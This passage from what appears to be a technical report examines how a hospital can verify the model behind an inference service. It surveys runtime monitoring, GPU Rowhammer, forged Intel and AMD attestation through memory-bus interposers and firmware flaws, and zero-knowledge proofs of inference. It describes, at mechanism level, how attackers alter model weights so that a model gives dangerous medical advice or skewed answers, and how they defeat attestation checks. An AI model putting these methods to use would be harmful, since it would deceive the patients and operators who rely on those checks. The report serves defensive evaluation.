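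Hashing less often makes this gap wider. If PAL\*M had hashed Llama before every question in the 50-question session instead of once, hashing alone would have taken more than 20 minutes. Repeating the hash every hour is a compromise. At 28 seconds each time, it would take less than 1% of the server's time and would limit how long a crude change could go unnoticed. The new hash would have to cover the copy in the GPU's memory, because that copy produces the answers. An intruder who made a change and reversed it before the next hash would escape detection.

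Laminator's shortcut for single predictions has the same weakness. Once the hardware has attested the signing key, an intruder who takes over the program can use the key to sign false answers that pass the check.

### Recording what happens during a run

EVOLVE, which Chantasantitam and colleagues published in November 2026, monitors the program while it runs and provides the proof of execution described earlier. It has two parts, an instrumentor and a monitor.

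When a developer compiles the program, the instrumentor replaces each instruction that writes to memory with a call to the monitor, except for writes to a function's temporary variables. It does the same for indirect calls, which are jumps whose destination the program computes as it runs. Attackers often target these jumps because changing one stored address can redirect the program.

The monitor is in the virtual machine's firmware, in memory that the program is not permitted to change. It tracks which section of memory belongs to each model and which sections hold the input, the output and the monitor's own records. Suppose the virtual machine contains a large model and a small one, and the hospital requests the large one. If the small model's code tries to write the answer, the monitor detects from the caller's address that this code has no permission, blocks the write and records a violation.

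The record consists of four flags:

| Flag | Starting value | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Begin | 0 | Becomes 1 when the monitor starts the requested operation |
| Finish | 0 | Becomes 1 when the operation returns |
| Memory writes | 1 | Becomes 0 after a forbidden write |
| Indirect calls | 1 | Becomes 0 after a forbidden call |

At the end, the monitor puts the input, the output and the flags in the report data. The verifier accepts the evidence only if all four flags are 1. The monitor does not stop every violation. For instance, the program can jump into another model's code, but the flag for indirect calls then stays at 0, so the verifier rejects the answer.

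The list of forbidden writes does not include overwriting a model's weights. The prototype's weights are part of the compiled program, so their safety presumably depends on keeping them in memory that the processor treats as read-only. A language model that loads its weights from a file would need similar protection.

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested EVOLVE on two kinds of small classifier. With EVOLVE, a request took on average 1.07 times as long as without it for decision trees, and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. In the worst case, a request took 3.73 times as long. Each monitored write adds about half a microsecond, so programs that write often and calculate little slow down most. EVOLVE added less than two milliseconds to every request.

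These figures do not carry over to a language model. The largest classifier took up 29 MB of memory, about one five-hundredth the size of the hospital's model, and the largest neural network took up only 8 MB. Everything ran on the main processor without an operating system. NVIDIA's drivers need an operating system's kernel, and routing all of the kernel's writes through the monitor would be slow. The kernel also controls how memory is divided, so EVOLVE's fixed sections would no longer keep the models separate. Even with those problems solved, the monitor could not observe what the GPU writes to its own memory, where nearly all of a language model's computation takes place.

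The proof also depends on the monitor's code being correct. Chantasantitam and colleagues mathematically verified the small functions that decide whether to allow a write or a call, but not the rest of the monitor. EVOLVE convincingly demonstrates that software can record a run on existing servers, but a hospital that uses a large model on a GPU cannot yet obtain this kind of evidence.

### Memory faults in GPUs

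Weights can also change without any program writing to them. In a Rowhammer attack, a program's use of its own memory disturbs neighbouring cells and flips bits in them. Researchers had known about this attack in ordinary computer memory for about a decade when *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated it on an NVIDIA GPU. The flipped bits reduced the accuracy of machine learning models by up to 80%.

NVIDIA recommended turning on error correction, which stores extra bits so that the GPU can repair small errors. This was enough at the time because the attack caused only about 16 bit flips per gigabyte. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte in *GPUThor*, on four workstation GPUs with error correction off. Error correction on these cards can repair one wrong bit in a 16-byte block and detect two, but three may pass as correct data. In the areas they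 tested, they found 387 blocks with two flipped bits and two blocks with three.

With error correction on, the attack crashed an RTX A6000 about once an hour. It also let an ordinary user gain full control of the machine. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* attributes that result to all four GPUs, but Lin and colleagues could turn on error correction only for the A6000, because they rented the other three from cloud providers that did not offer the setting. NVIDIA issued a security notice in August 2026. OSG, a research computing organisation, told its security contacts that the attack had no CVE number (OSG, 2026), so a hospital that tracks flaws by CVE number could miss it.

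Attestation would not have shown the flipped bits. The four GPUs are older than the H100 and have no confidential mode, so they cannot produce the GPU report that the hospital's verifier requires. The hospital would have rejected them for lacking that report, without learning anything about Rowhammer.

If the same fault occurred instead in a GPU with confidential mode, the firmware and configuration covered by its report would be unchanged, and the hash taken when the program loaded the weights would still be correct. EVOLVE would also miss the change, because it checks the writes that a program requests, and a disturbed cell changes without a request. Hashing the weights again in the GPU's memory would reveal a flipped bit, as long as the attacker had not also taken over the program that computes the hash.

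The risk to the hospital's own server seems small at present. The H100 uses a different type of memory from the GPUs that Lin and colleagues tested. The attacker must also run a program on the victim's GPU, either by sharing it with the victim or from an ordinary user account on the same machine. A hospital that rents a whole GPU for one virtual machine does not share it, so the attacker would first have to break into that virtual machine.

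### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

On October 29, 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration of what an attacker could do by controlling the machine running a model. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes it as a joint project with NVIDIA. According to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, the researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. An altered model also advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium said such an attack takes less than a minute and users would notice nothing.

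The company's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), calls the underlying problem an "integrity gap". Someone verifies the model's files and the program loads them into memory, where a component with enough privileges can then change them. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, names the host machine as the easiest target. The report also describes a result less blatant than bad medical advice, in which a model that writes software begins to choose unsafe components.

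Eclypsium has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It sells a platform for checking the hardware and firmware of AI data centres, and it belongs to NVIDIA's Inception programme, which gives it access to NVIDIA's technology and contacts. NVIDIA announced its own security platform around the same time. However, 何 reports that two independent hardware security experts supported the findings, and the academic work on EVOLVE starts from the same gap. The demonstration is good evidence that altered memory can produce dangerous answers, but weaker evidence of how often attackers could alter memory on a well-protected server.

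NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory access protections can block them. Whether this would reassure the hospital depends on where the attacker is.

| Attacker's position | Effect on the model | What attestation would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| In control of the host of an ordinary server | The attacker can change the weights | The server has no valid report, so the hospital would have sent it no records |
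| In control of the host of a confidential server | The memory protection should block the change | A valid report, which would be correct |
| Inside the confidential virtual machine | The attacker may be able to change the weights | A valid report from start-up, which would no longer describe the model |

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes roughly the same protections and limits. Confidential computing should keep people who run the host, storage or network from reading the weights or the decrypted memory. It does not protect against side channels, physical attacks or vulnerable inference code inside the virtual machine.

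An attack like the one on the chest-pain advice is therefore a strong reason to demand a confidential server, but a valid start-up report cannot rule out such an attack. The hospital could also send the server the same test cases every hour and compare the answers with earlier ones. This would catch a model that had become generally worse, as in *GPUHammer*, but it would probably miss a change aimed at one kind of patient, just as standard benchmarks missed the single false fact in PoisonGPT.

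## How hardware reports have been forged

Since autumn 2025, researchers have produced hardware reports that were false when signed, even though their signatures traced back to Intel or AMD. This differs from altering a model after start-up, where the report was true when the server signed it. The researchers broke three assumptions behind hardware attestation: that signing keys stay secret, that memory returns the latest data written to it, and that the chip's firmware and internal connections work correctly.

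### Signing keys read from the memory bus

A server keeps most of its data in memory modules outside the processor. In a TEE, the processor encrypts this data before sending it over the memory bus, the wiring between the processor and those modules. Anyone who can open the server can tap this wiring with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

The tap is useful despite the encryption because current server processors encrypt deterministically, so the same value stored at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a program writes the digits of a secret, one after another, to a single address. The ciphertexts here are invented.

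| Digit written | Ciphertext on the bus |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9c |
| 1 | 41 |
| 2 | e7 |

An attacker who has learned these pairs and then sees 41, e7, 41 knows that the program wrote 1, 2, 1, even without the encryption key.

WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used this weakness against Intel SGX. It required physical access to the server and an interposer built from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The researchers had to slow the memory down so that their equipment could keep up. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, explains that the researchers built a dictionary of known values and ciphertexts, used it to recover the quoting enclave's attestation key, and could then forge quotes indistinguishable from real ones. The attack worked on third-generation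 Xeon processors, which use older DDR4 memory.

Later that autumn, several of the same researchers extended the method to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their set-up for under $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated signal recorder. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system, which a dishonest owner already does.

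They went one step further up Intel's certificate chain than WireTap had. The target was the PCK, which vouches for a server's attestation key. When a program signs something with this type of key, it looks up entries in a table in memory, and the lookups depend on a one-time secret number. By recognising the ciphertexts, Chuang and colleagues worked out that number from a single signature, which is enough to calculate the private key. They could then certify attestation keys of their own:

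Intel's root certificate → stolen PCK → attacker's own attestation key → invented quote

The attacked processors had the status "UpToDate", so requiring current firmware would not have protected the hospital. A quote forged this way would pass all nine of the hospital's checks. The certificates are genuine, and Intel has no reason to revoke them until it learns of the theft. The forger can copy the approved measurements from a public release, set the debug flag to 0, and include the hospital's nonce.

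Binding the report to the connection does not help either. Attested TLS detects a report that comes from a different machine than the one the verifier is connected to. Here the verifier is connected to the forger's own machine, and the forger can write that connection's secret into the quote.

The GPU report fails in the same way. Chuang and colleagues tested dstack, a toolkit for running containers in TDX, and found they could present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They passed both checks while running a language model's user interface with no TEE protection. PAL\*M's link between the two reports does not prevent this, because its measured code is not running when a forger writes the quote, and the forger can put any GPU token in it.

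AMD's newest server processors have an option called ciphertext hiding, which prevents the hypervisor from reading a protected machine's encrypted memory but does not stop someone from reading the memory bus. With the option enabled, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine. Those keys belonged to the customer's software, not AMD, so an attacker could use them to impersonate the customer's server but not to forge an AMD report.

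### Why one stolen key affects everyone

A hospital that accepts any up-to-date Intel server relies on the keys of all such servers in the world, including those in places it has never heard of. Let *p* be the probability that someone has extracted the key of a given server, and *N* the number of servers whose reports the hospital would accept. If thefts are independent, the probability that at least one accepted key is in the wrong hands is

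P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose *p* is one in 100,000.

| Servers the hospital accepts | Probability that a thief has at least one key |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 20 | 0.02% |
| 1,000,000 | More than 99.99% |

Real thefts would not be independent, and nobody knows *p*. But a thief needs only one key and can choose the easiest target, such as a used server they have bought. Good locks at the hospital's cloud provider would not prevent this, because the thief never has to enter the building. To use the key against the hospital, the thief would still have to divert the hospital's connection, which the cloud operator can do easily.

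A forged report puts the supplier at risk too, because a thief could use it to get the key to the fine-tuned weights from the supplier's broker without attacking the hospital or the supplier.

Compromising one machine does the most damage when many machines share the same secret. Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts, gives the same master key to every machine that validates its transactions. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from one machine's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. They did not need the machine's attestation key to do this.

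### Memory that returns old data

Encrypting memory hides its contents but does not guarantee freshness, which means that a read returns the latest value written. Suppose a processor stores the number 12 in encrypted form and later writes 15 to the same address. If a device on the memory bus discards the second write, the old ciphertext remains, and the processor decrypts it correctly as 12. A checksum does not solve this, because the old checksum still matches the old data.

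De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, exploited this gap with an interposer that drops selected memory writes. The researchers paid $159 per set of parts when buying enough for ten, excluding design and assembly. An attacker needs one short visit to install the board and then controls the attack through software. The board runs at the memory's full speed, so it avoids the slowdown that a server's owner might notice with earlier DDR5 interposers.

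DDRop was also the first active interposer attack on DDR5, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). TEE.fail only observed memory traffic. Battering RAM, which the press described in October 2025, changed what the processor read from memory, but it worked only on DDR4 because it relied on swapping addresses in a way that DDR5 prevents.

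On Intel TDX, DDRop targets page tables, which determine what memory a virtual machine may use. The TDX module normally clears a new page table before use. DDRop drops the writes that would clear it, so the table keeps contents that the attacker prepared, and the attacker's virtual machine can access memory that belongs to others.

The attacker's next options depend on which of two protection modes the server uses. The default is logical integrity. The optional mode, cryptographic integrity, is stronger because it also detects data written under another virtual machine's encryption key.

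| Result | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on debug mode in a victim's virtual machine and read its memory | Works, with a 50% chance per attempt | Not shown |
| Make the attacker's own virtual machine report a trusted launch measurement | Works | Works |

The attacker switches on debug mode by overwriting part of the victim's protected settings. The new data decrypts to random bits under the victim's key, so the debug bit is 1 about half the time. At least one of five independent attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. De Meulemeester and colleagues then restored the original data, which left the victim running with its attestation status unchanged.

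Cryptographic integrity does not stop the forged measurement because the attacker tampers with a virtual machine that uses the attacker's own key, so no data moves from one key to another. The TDX module then certifies a launch measurement copied from an approved system, while the virtual machine runs software of the attacker's choice.

The forged measurement is more dangerous to the hospital, which would send patient records directly to the rogue machine. The run-time registers would not expose the forgery. They hold whatever hashes the start-up software enters, and the launch measurement is the only evidence that this software can be trusted. A malicious virtual BIOS can enter the hashes of an approved kernel and then load a different one.

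DDRop also interferes with protected virtual machines on AMD processors, but De Meulemeester and colleagues report forged attestation only for TDX.

### Faults in AMD's firmware and interconnect

A remote attacker cannot install an interposer, but in 2026 a group at ETH Zurich published a series of attacks on AMD SEV-SNP that work without physical access to the server. These attacks require control of the hypervisor, and in some cases the BIOS, which a dishonest cloud operator would have.

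SEV-SNP relies on the Reverse Map Table, which lists the owner and access rights for every page of memory. The table is so large that AMD keeps it in ordinary memory, where it protects itself as well as everything else. *RMPocalypse*, a forerunner of these attacks, points out that the table cannot protect anything at start-up because it does not exist yet. The AMD Secure Processor has to fill it in correctly first.

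Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, in *FABRICKED*, stopped the Secure Processor from completing the table. The Secure Processor's data travels over the Infinity Fabric, AMD's internal network connecting processor cores, memory and devices. The BIOS sets some of the network's routing rules, and AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted. With a modified BIOS, the researchers sent the Secure Processor's writes to the wrong place, so the table remained incomplete while SEV-SNP appeared to start normally. They could then forge attestation reports and turn on debug mode in a running virtual machine.

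The BreakFAST attack requires control of only the hypervisor. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, in *BREAKFAST* (2026), found that the Secure Processor uses its highest privileges even for routine requests from the hypervisor. They made it write values of their choice into the chip's control settings by changing where certain addresses lead. This is called a confused deputy attack, because a privileged component uses its authority for someone else. The researchers switched off the protection that keeps devices out of confidential memory, then forged reports and enabled debug mode. The attacks took between 1 and 25 milliseconds and succeeded every time.

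*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) produces stale data, as DDRop does, but in software. Processor cores keep recent data in caches, which the Secure Processor normally checks before reading from memory. Schlüter and Shinde found a setting that made the Secure Processor ignore the caches, so it read old data, and the caches could later overwrite what it had written. This gave them control over a protected page that contains the virtual machine's measurement and its debug setting. They used this control to turn on debug mode and read the memory of a machine that had passed attestation.

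AMD's assessment of this attack is milder. According to AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* (2026), an attacker has to time the steps precisely, but Schlüter and Shinde report that the attack always worked. Their demonstration on two processor models is better evidence than AMD's general description, though a busy production server might behave differently from one in a laboratory.

In November 2026 the same line of research produced *Mior* (2026), which describes redirecting the Secure Processor's traffic to a device that the attacker controls. The Secure Processor appears to check its data by reading it back, and the device returns the expected answers, so start-up passes those checks even though part of the table is missing. In one test, the researchers copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, whose reports then described the harmless software. They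 also read and wrote another machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

Mior requires control of the hypervisor, the BIOS and a device such as a graphics card. A company that rents out GPU servers controls all three. The fix for Fabricked does not stop Mior, because Mior exploits a separate flaw. The researchers tested only one Zen 5 processor but consider the two previous generations potentially affected.

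Researchers have not examined Intel processors as closely. Schlüter and colleagues first looked at both companies' designs but quickly gave up on Intel's because its checking mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. AMD publishes more of its code, which made the flaws easier to find. Staleus does not apply to Intel's TDX, which has no equivalent of AMD's Secure Processor as its root of trust. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde's web page *BreakFAST* (2026) leaves open whether Intel has weaknesses similar to the one they used. The smaller number of published attacks of this kind on Intel is therefore not enough reason for a hospital to choose it.

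### Attacks that break isolation without forging a report

Two other attacks on SEV-SNP give the operator access to a virtual machine whose report is accurate. StackWarp changes a virtual machine's stack pointer, the register that tracks where a program keeps its temporary data, so the attacker can redirect the program and run code inside the protected machine. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the researchers recovered a 2,048-bit private key from one faulty signature and gained control of the machine's kernel. The attack affects every AMD generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* page.

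The StackWarp attack works when hyper-threading is on. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *StackWarp* that leaving it on undermines SEV-SNP's integrity guarantees. Their German research centre, CISPA, advises operators in its own *StackWarp* (2026) to install the available updates and temporarily turn hyper-threading off for sensitive virtual machines. The hospital can check the hyper-threading setting itself, because an AMD report includes the launch policy, which covers multithreading as well as debug mode.

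Skyfall only reads data. When a hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, the processor leaves some of the machine's saved data in a cache, and the hypervisor can infer that data from timing. According to The Hacker News, the researchers recovered a disk-encryption key this way after modifying the virtual machine to pause while the key was exposed. In a real attack, the hypervisor would have to step through the program until the key appeared. *SKYFALL* lists two other uses, reading AMD's decrypted microcode and reading another protected area of memory, but does not mention forging reports.

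These attacks still matter for attestation because a server's TLS key, or a key that signs individual answers, is inside the virtual machine. If Skyfall or StackWarp exposes the TLS key, the attacker has the private key that many relay attacks on attested TLS require. This weakens the argument that relay attacks are impractical because the key never leaves the TEE.

The virtual TPM on an AMD server can also fail. Many TPM implementations build on shared reference code, and AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* describes flaws in that code, rated as high as 8.5 out of 10 in severity, that could let a privileged attacker falsify TPM attestations. A hospital that relies on a virtual TPM should ask which code it uses and whether the operator has updated it.

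### Access, severity and fixes

In the table, "host" means control of the hypervisor, and a dash marks a missing number. Intel's and AMD's notices about TEE.fail give neither a CVE number nor a severity score.

| Attack | Access needed | Forged a report? | CVE | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical | Yes, Intel SGX | — | — | Intel considers it out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Physical | Yes, according to Keysight | — | — | Intel considers it out of scope |
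| TEE.fail | Physical and operating system | Yes, Intel SGX and TDX | — | — | None planned by AMD; Intel considers it out of scope |
| DDRop | One physical visit, host and BIOS | Yes, Intel TDX | — | — | — |
| Fabricked | Host and BIOS | Yes | CVE-2025-54510 | 5.9 | Firmware, November–December 2025 |
| BreakFAST | Host | Yes | CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972 | 5.9 and 8.5 | Firmware, November–December 2025 |
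| Staleus | Host | Altered the data behind the report | CVE-2025-54509 | 4.0 | Firmware, November–December 2025 |
| Mior | Host, BIOS and a device | Yes | — | — | Security firmware, August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
| StackWarp | Host, with hyper-threading on | No | CVE-2025-29943 | — | Microcode, July and October 2025 |
| Skyfall | Host | No | CVE-2026-40671 | — | Microcode, August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |

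The dates are for AMD's main server processors. Embedded versions usually got their fixes months later.

The severity scores understate how serious these flaws are for the hospital. AMD scored Fabricked at 5.9 and Staleus at 4.0, partly because the attacker needs administrator privileges on the server. That requirement is a real obstacle on an ordinary machine, but a hospital that uses a TEE because it distrusts the operator already assumes the attacker has those privileges. An administrator who treats only flaws above 7 as urgent would have ignored both attacks, even though they defeat the purpose of the TEE.

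### Whether physical attacks count

Intel and AMD do not dispute that the interposer attacks work. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) notice says such attacks remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise offers no mitigations. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to a report about making memory addresses overlap, an idea Battering RAM also used.

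In addition to attacks that require physical access, AMD excludes a set of software attacks from its threat model in *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*, although a malicious hypervisor can carry them out remotely. AMD does sometimes fix out-of-scope attacks. As an extra precaution, it provided updates for the attack described in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), which requires physical access.

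Chuang and colleagues see a gap between this threat model and the way people use the technology. Manufacturers design server TEEs for data centres and rely on the operator to keep attackers away from the hardware, but many customers buy them so that they don't have to trust the operator. In some blockchain networks, anyone may join with a machine at home, so the person the TEE is meant to keep out has physical access to it. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes the aim of a TEE as separating who runs a chip from who secures it and who controls the data. That separation is incomplete if the operator has to guard the memory bus.

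De Meulemeester and colleagues answer the objection about physical access by describing three kinds of attacker who could get it. A technician or contractor may already have access to the rack. Someone in the supply chain could install an interposer, or swap a memory module for a modified one, before the server reaches the data centre. A government or police force could compel even an honest operator to let it in.

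The manufacturers document the exclusion, and it is no surprise that a chip cannot fully protect data it sends over exposed wiring. But a hospital that reads only "protected even from the cloud provider" in a brochure would be misled. The TEE protects against the provider's software, anyone who breaks into it remotely, and the provider's staff as long as they don't have physical access to the server's memory. That may be enough for patient records, but probably not for a state secret that a foreign government could compel the operator to hand over.

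### Defences and what they leave exposed

Updates can repair faults in firmware. AMD fixed Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus in the same packages for its two newest generations, and gave these to server makers four to seven months before the public announcements. The hospital's verifier must then refuse older versions, or a dishonest operator can skip the update. An AMD report has separate version numbers for separate components, so a verifier that compares only one number could accept a server that lacks a fix. For the EPYC 9005 series, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) sets the minimum SNP firmware number at 5 to rule out Fabricked. For BreakFAST, AMD (2026) requires the number for the component labelled TEE to be at least 2. On the older EPYC 7003 series, the notices also list a "mitigation bit" for these flaws.

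Newly discovered flaws remain exploitable until a fix arrives. The researchers published their account of Mior before AMD's planned release date for the platform firmware, and each server maker then has to turn AMD's package into its own BIOS update.

Updates help much less against interposers. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through microcode. TCB recovery, Intel's process for raising the accepted firmware version, could lead a strict verifier to treat a stolen key as out of date. But a thief who still has the server and the interposer can extract the server's new key.

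Guarded data centres make physical attacks harder. Cameras, locked racks and having two people present for every repair would deter a technician acting alone, but they offer little protection against tampering before delivery or an order from a government. They also do not help if the hospital's report comes from a machine elsewhere, and an ordinary attestation report does not give the machine's location.

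Since TEE.fail, some services have added evidence of a machine's location. Chuang and colleagues describe checks that let users confirm a server is in a secure cloud facility rather than an attacker's home. On AMD servers, requiring a report signed with the cloud provider's VLEK would also exclude a forger who bought a used server. But the cloud provider usually vouches for the location, and the hospital set out not to trust the provider.

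A stricter verifier accepts only processors on a list, an approach called admission by permission. The hospital could ask for the identities of 20 servers, have an independent inspector examine the machines, and then reject keys from any others. In the earlier calculation, this reduces the chance of relying on a stolen key from near certainty to 0.02%. It is the most useful measure a hospital can take today against keys stolen elsewhere, and it would also have kept out a rogue DDRop machine not on the list.

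But a list reflects only what the inspector found at the time of the visit. DDRop takes minutes to install, so someone could add the interposer the following week without changing the server's identity. The list also needs updating whenever the provider replaces a processor. Blockchain networks that let anyone join would have to stop doing so if they relied on a list.

Better memory protection would remove the weakness. The processor could keep a counter for every block of memory and raise it with each write. Including the counter in the encryption makes the same value encrypt differently each time, which defeats the dictionaries used in WireTap and TEE.fail. A checksum that covers the counter lets the processor detect old data, which defeats DDRop. To stop an attacker from restoring an old counter too, the processor can arrange the counters in a tree, like the Merkle tree in a transparency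 log, and keep the root inside the chip.

Intel's earlier SGX processors for personal computers had stronger protection of this kind, but for only 512 MB of memory. Chuang and colleagues attribute the change to demand for up to 1 TB on servers. The overhead of the stronger protection grows with memory size. In an illustrative design with one eight-byte counter for each 64-byte block, a terabyte needs about 17 billion counters, which take up 128 GB. If each node of the tree covers eight below it, the tree has 12 levels, compared with 8 for 512 MB, and a read may have to check all of them if none is cached. Chuang and colleagues say that combining this protection with large memories needs more research.

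Hospitals would also have to wait for new processors, and even those would not stop attacks like Fabricked and Mior, which change the routing inside the chip so that the Secure Processor's writes never reach the right memory.

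## Evidence that does not depend on trusted hardware

If the hospital decides that it cannot rely on the chip makers' keys or on the people with access to the server, it can still check which model wrote a letter. The provider can attach a mathematical proof to the letter, a second party can repeat some of the computation, or the hospital can compare the service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model.

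These methods usually do not hide patient records from the operator, whose machine has to read a request to answer it. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception, in which methods that let a server run a model on data it cannot read also provide verification with little further overhead. Otherwise, a hospital that does without the TEE has to remove identifying details from its records or let the operator see them.

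### A proof that an answer came from committed weights

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret values behind it. For a language model, the supplier first publishes a commitment *C*, a short value that fixes the weights *W* much as a hash does. The provider then attaches to each answer *y* a proof that it knows weights for which

Commit(*W*) = *C* and *y* = F(*W*, *x*, *r*)

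Here *x* is the request, *r* is the random seed that determines the choice of words, and F is the model's computation. The hospital needs *C*, *x*, *y* and *r* to check the proof, but not the weights. A provider that ran a smaller model would have to break the cryptography to produce a proof that passes.

Checking a result can take much less computation than producing it, because a random test can expose an error. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. If a server claims that M is the product of matrices A and B, the verifier picks a random vector *v* and tests whether M*v* = A(B*v*). For example, if A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and *v* = (2, 3), then A(B*v*) = (104, 236), and the verifier rejects M if M*v* has any other value.

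| Claimed product M | M*v* | A(B*v*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which is correct | (104, 236) | (104, 236) | Pass |
| Rows (19, 22) and (43, 51) | (104, 239) | (104, 236) | Fail |

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this test needs about 1,365 times fewer multiplications than computing the product. A server that already knew *v* could invent a false product that passes, so it has to commit to M before learning *v*. Current proof systems use a related method called sumcheck, which reduces the product to a claim about one value calculated from the committed weights. The software derives the random numbers by hashing the server's earlier messages, so the two sides don't have to exchange messages back and forth.

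Such proofs work with whole numbers, but models normally use floating-point numbers, which computers round at every step. The provider must therefore serve an integer version of the model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) defines one in which the inputs determine every rounding and sampling decision. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the integer version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. Integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. The hospital should test the integer version on its own letters before relying on it.

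### Proving times in 2025 and 2026

In 2024, zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presented a faster system for much smaller models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed another system, DeepProve. Two systems published in November 2026 handle models of the size that companies serve.

| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time | Figure from |
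|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2 | Main processor | About 22 s | Solberg |
| DeepProve, 2026 | GPT-2 Small, 16 tokens | 32 processor threads | 104 s | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| DeepProve, 2026 | GPT-2 Large, 16 tokens | 32 processor threads | 526 s | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, 16.15 billion used per token | One H100 | About 111 tokens a second, in batches | Solberg |
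| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s, or 44 tokens a second | Solberg |

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which hides the weights and produces about 18.8 MB of proofs per request. But Solberg, who built the rival system, points out that a proof checks only one token by default, that it does not cover random sampling, and that a reply cut short passes as a complete, shorter reply. A discharge letter could therefore pass the check with a drug warning missing.

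FlashProve and Sable have similar overheads. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what a fast server needs to read the same text, and Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives 70 to 95 times. Sable's overhead is about 90 times when compared with a fast 8-bit engine. Its headline figure of 41 to 50 times is relative to its own integer engine.

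Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. A hospital that writes 200 letters a day could prove all of them for about $13 a day, using one GPU for five hours. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak secret weights. At that estimate, the hospital would expose its supplier's fine-tuned model in 100 days. The leak doesn't matter for the original open-weight model, because its weights are already public.

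The hospital also has to trust the proof software. FlashProve proves its protocol correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but only tests the programs that implement it. A bug in the verifier is probably a more realistic danger than a broken hash function.

A verifier that has the weights may not need a proof, because it can repeat the calculation itself. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) reports that proving one block of a language model took 40.9 seconds, checking the proof took 0.18 seconds, and repeating the calculation took 0.09 seconds. Zero-knowledge proofs are most useful when the supplier keeps the weights secret or the verifier has no GPU.

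Song proposes proving only random parts of the normal floating-point computation, with a small allowance for rounding. If a share σ of the work is wrong, *k* random samples all miss it with probability (1 − σ)^*k*. The default design takes 105 samples from each of three groups, which is enough to catch a provider that falsifies half the work in one group, even if it can retry 2^64 times. A provider that skips slightly less than half on every response can still pass. Lowering the threshold from half to a tenth takes 691 samples per group and about 6.6 times the proving work. The prototype took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, far fewer than the 7.5 billion in the hospital's model.

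### Proving how a model was trained

A proof of training has to cover every update to the weights. A 2023 study by Garg and colleagues reported an overhead of 518 to 4,200 times the training time for logistic regression, a simple statistical model (cited in Chantasantitam and colleagues, November 2026). This is one old result for a tiny model, but later figures for neural networks are also discouraging. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists a system that needs 882 seconds per training step for an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 102 days.

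Liang and colleagues avoid this by proving a test result instead:

1. The hospital chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts medical text, and a range of acceptable scores.
2. The supplier commits to the finished weights.
3. Only then does the hospital choose the test letters and send them.
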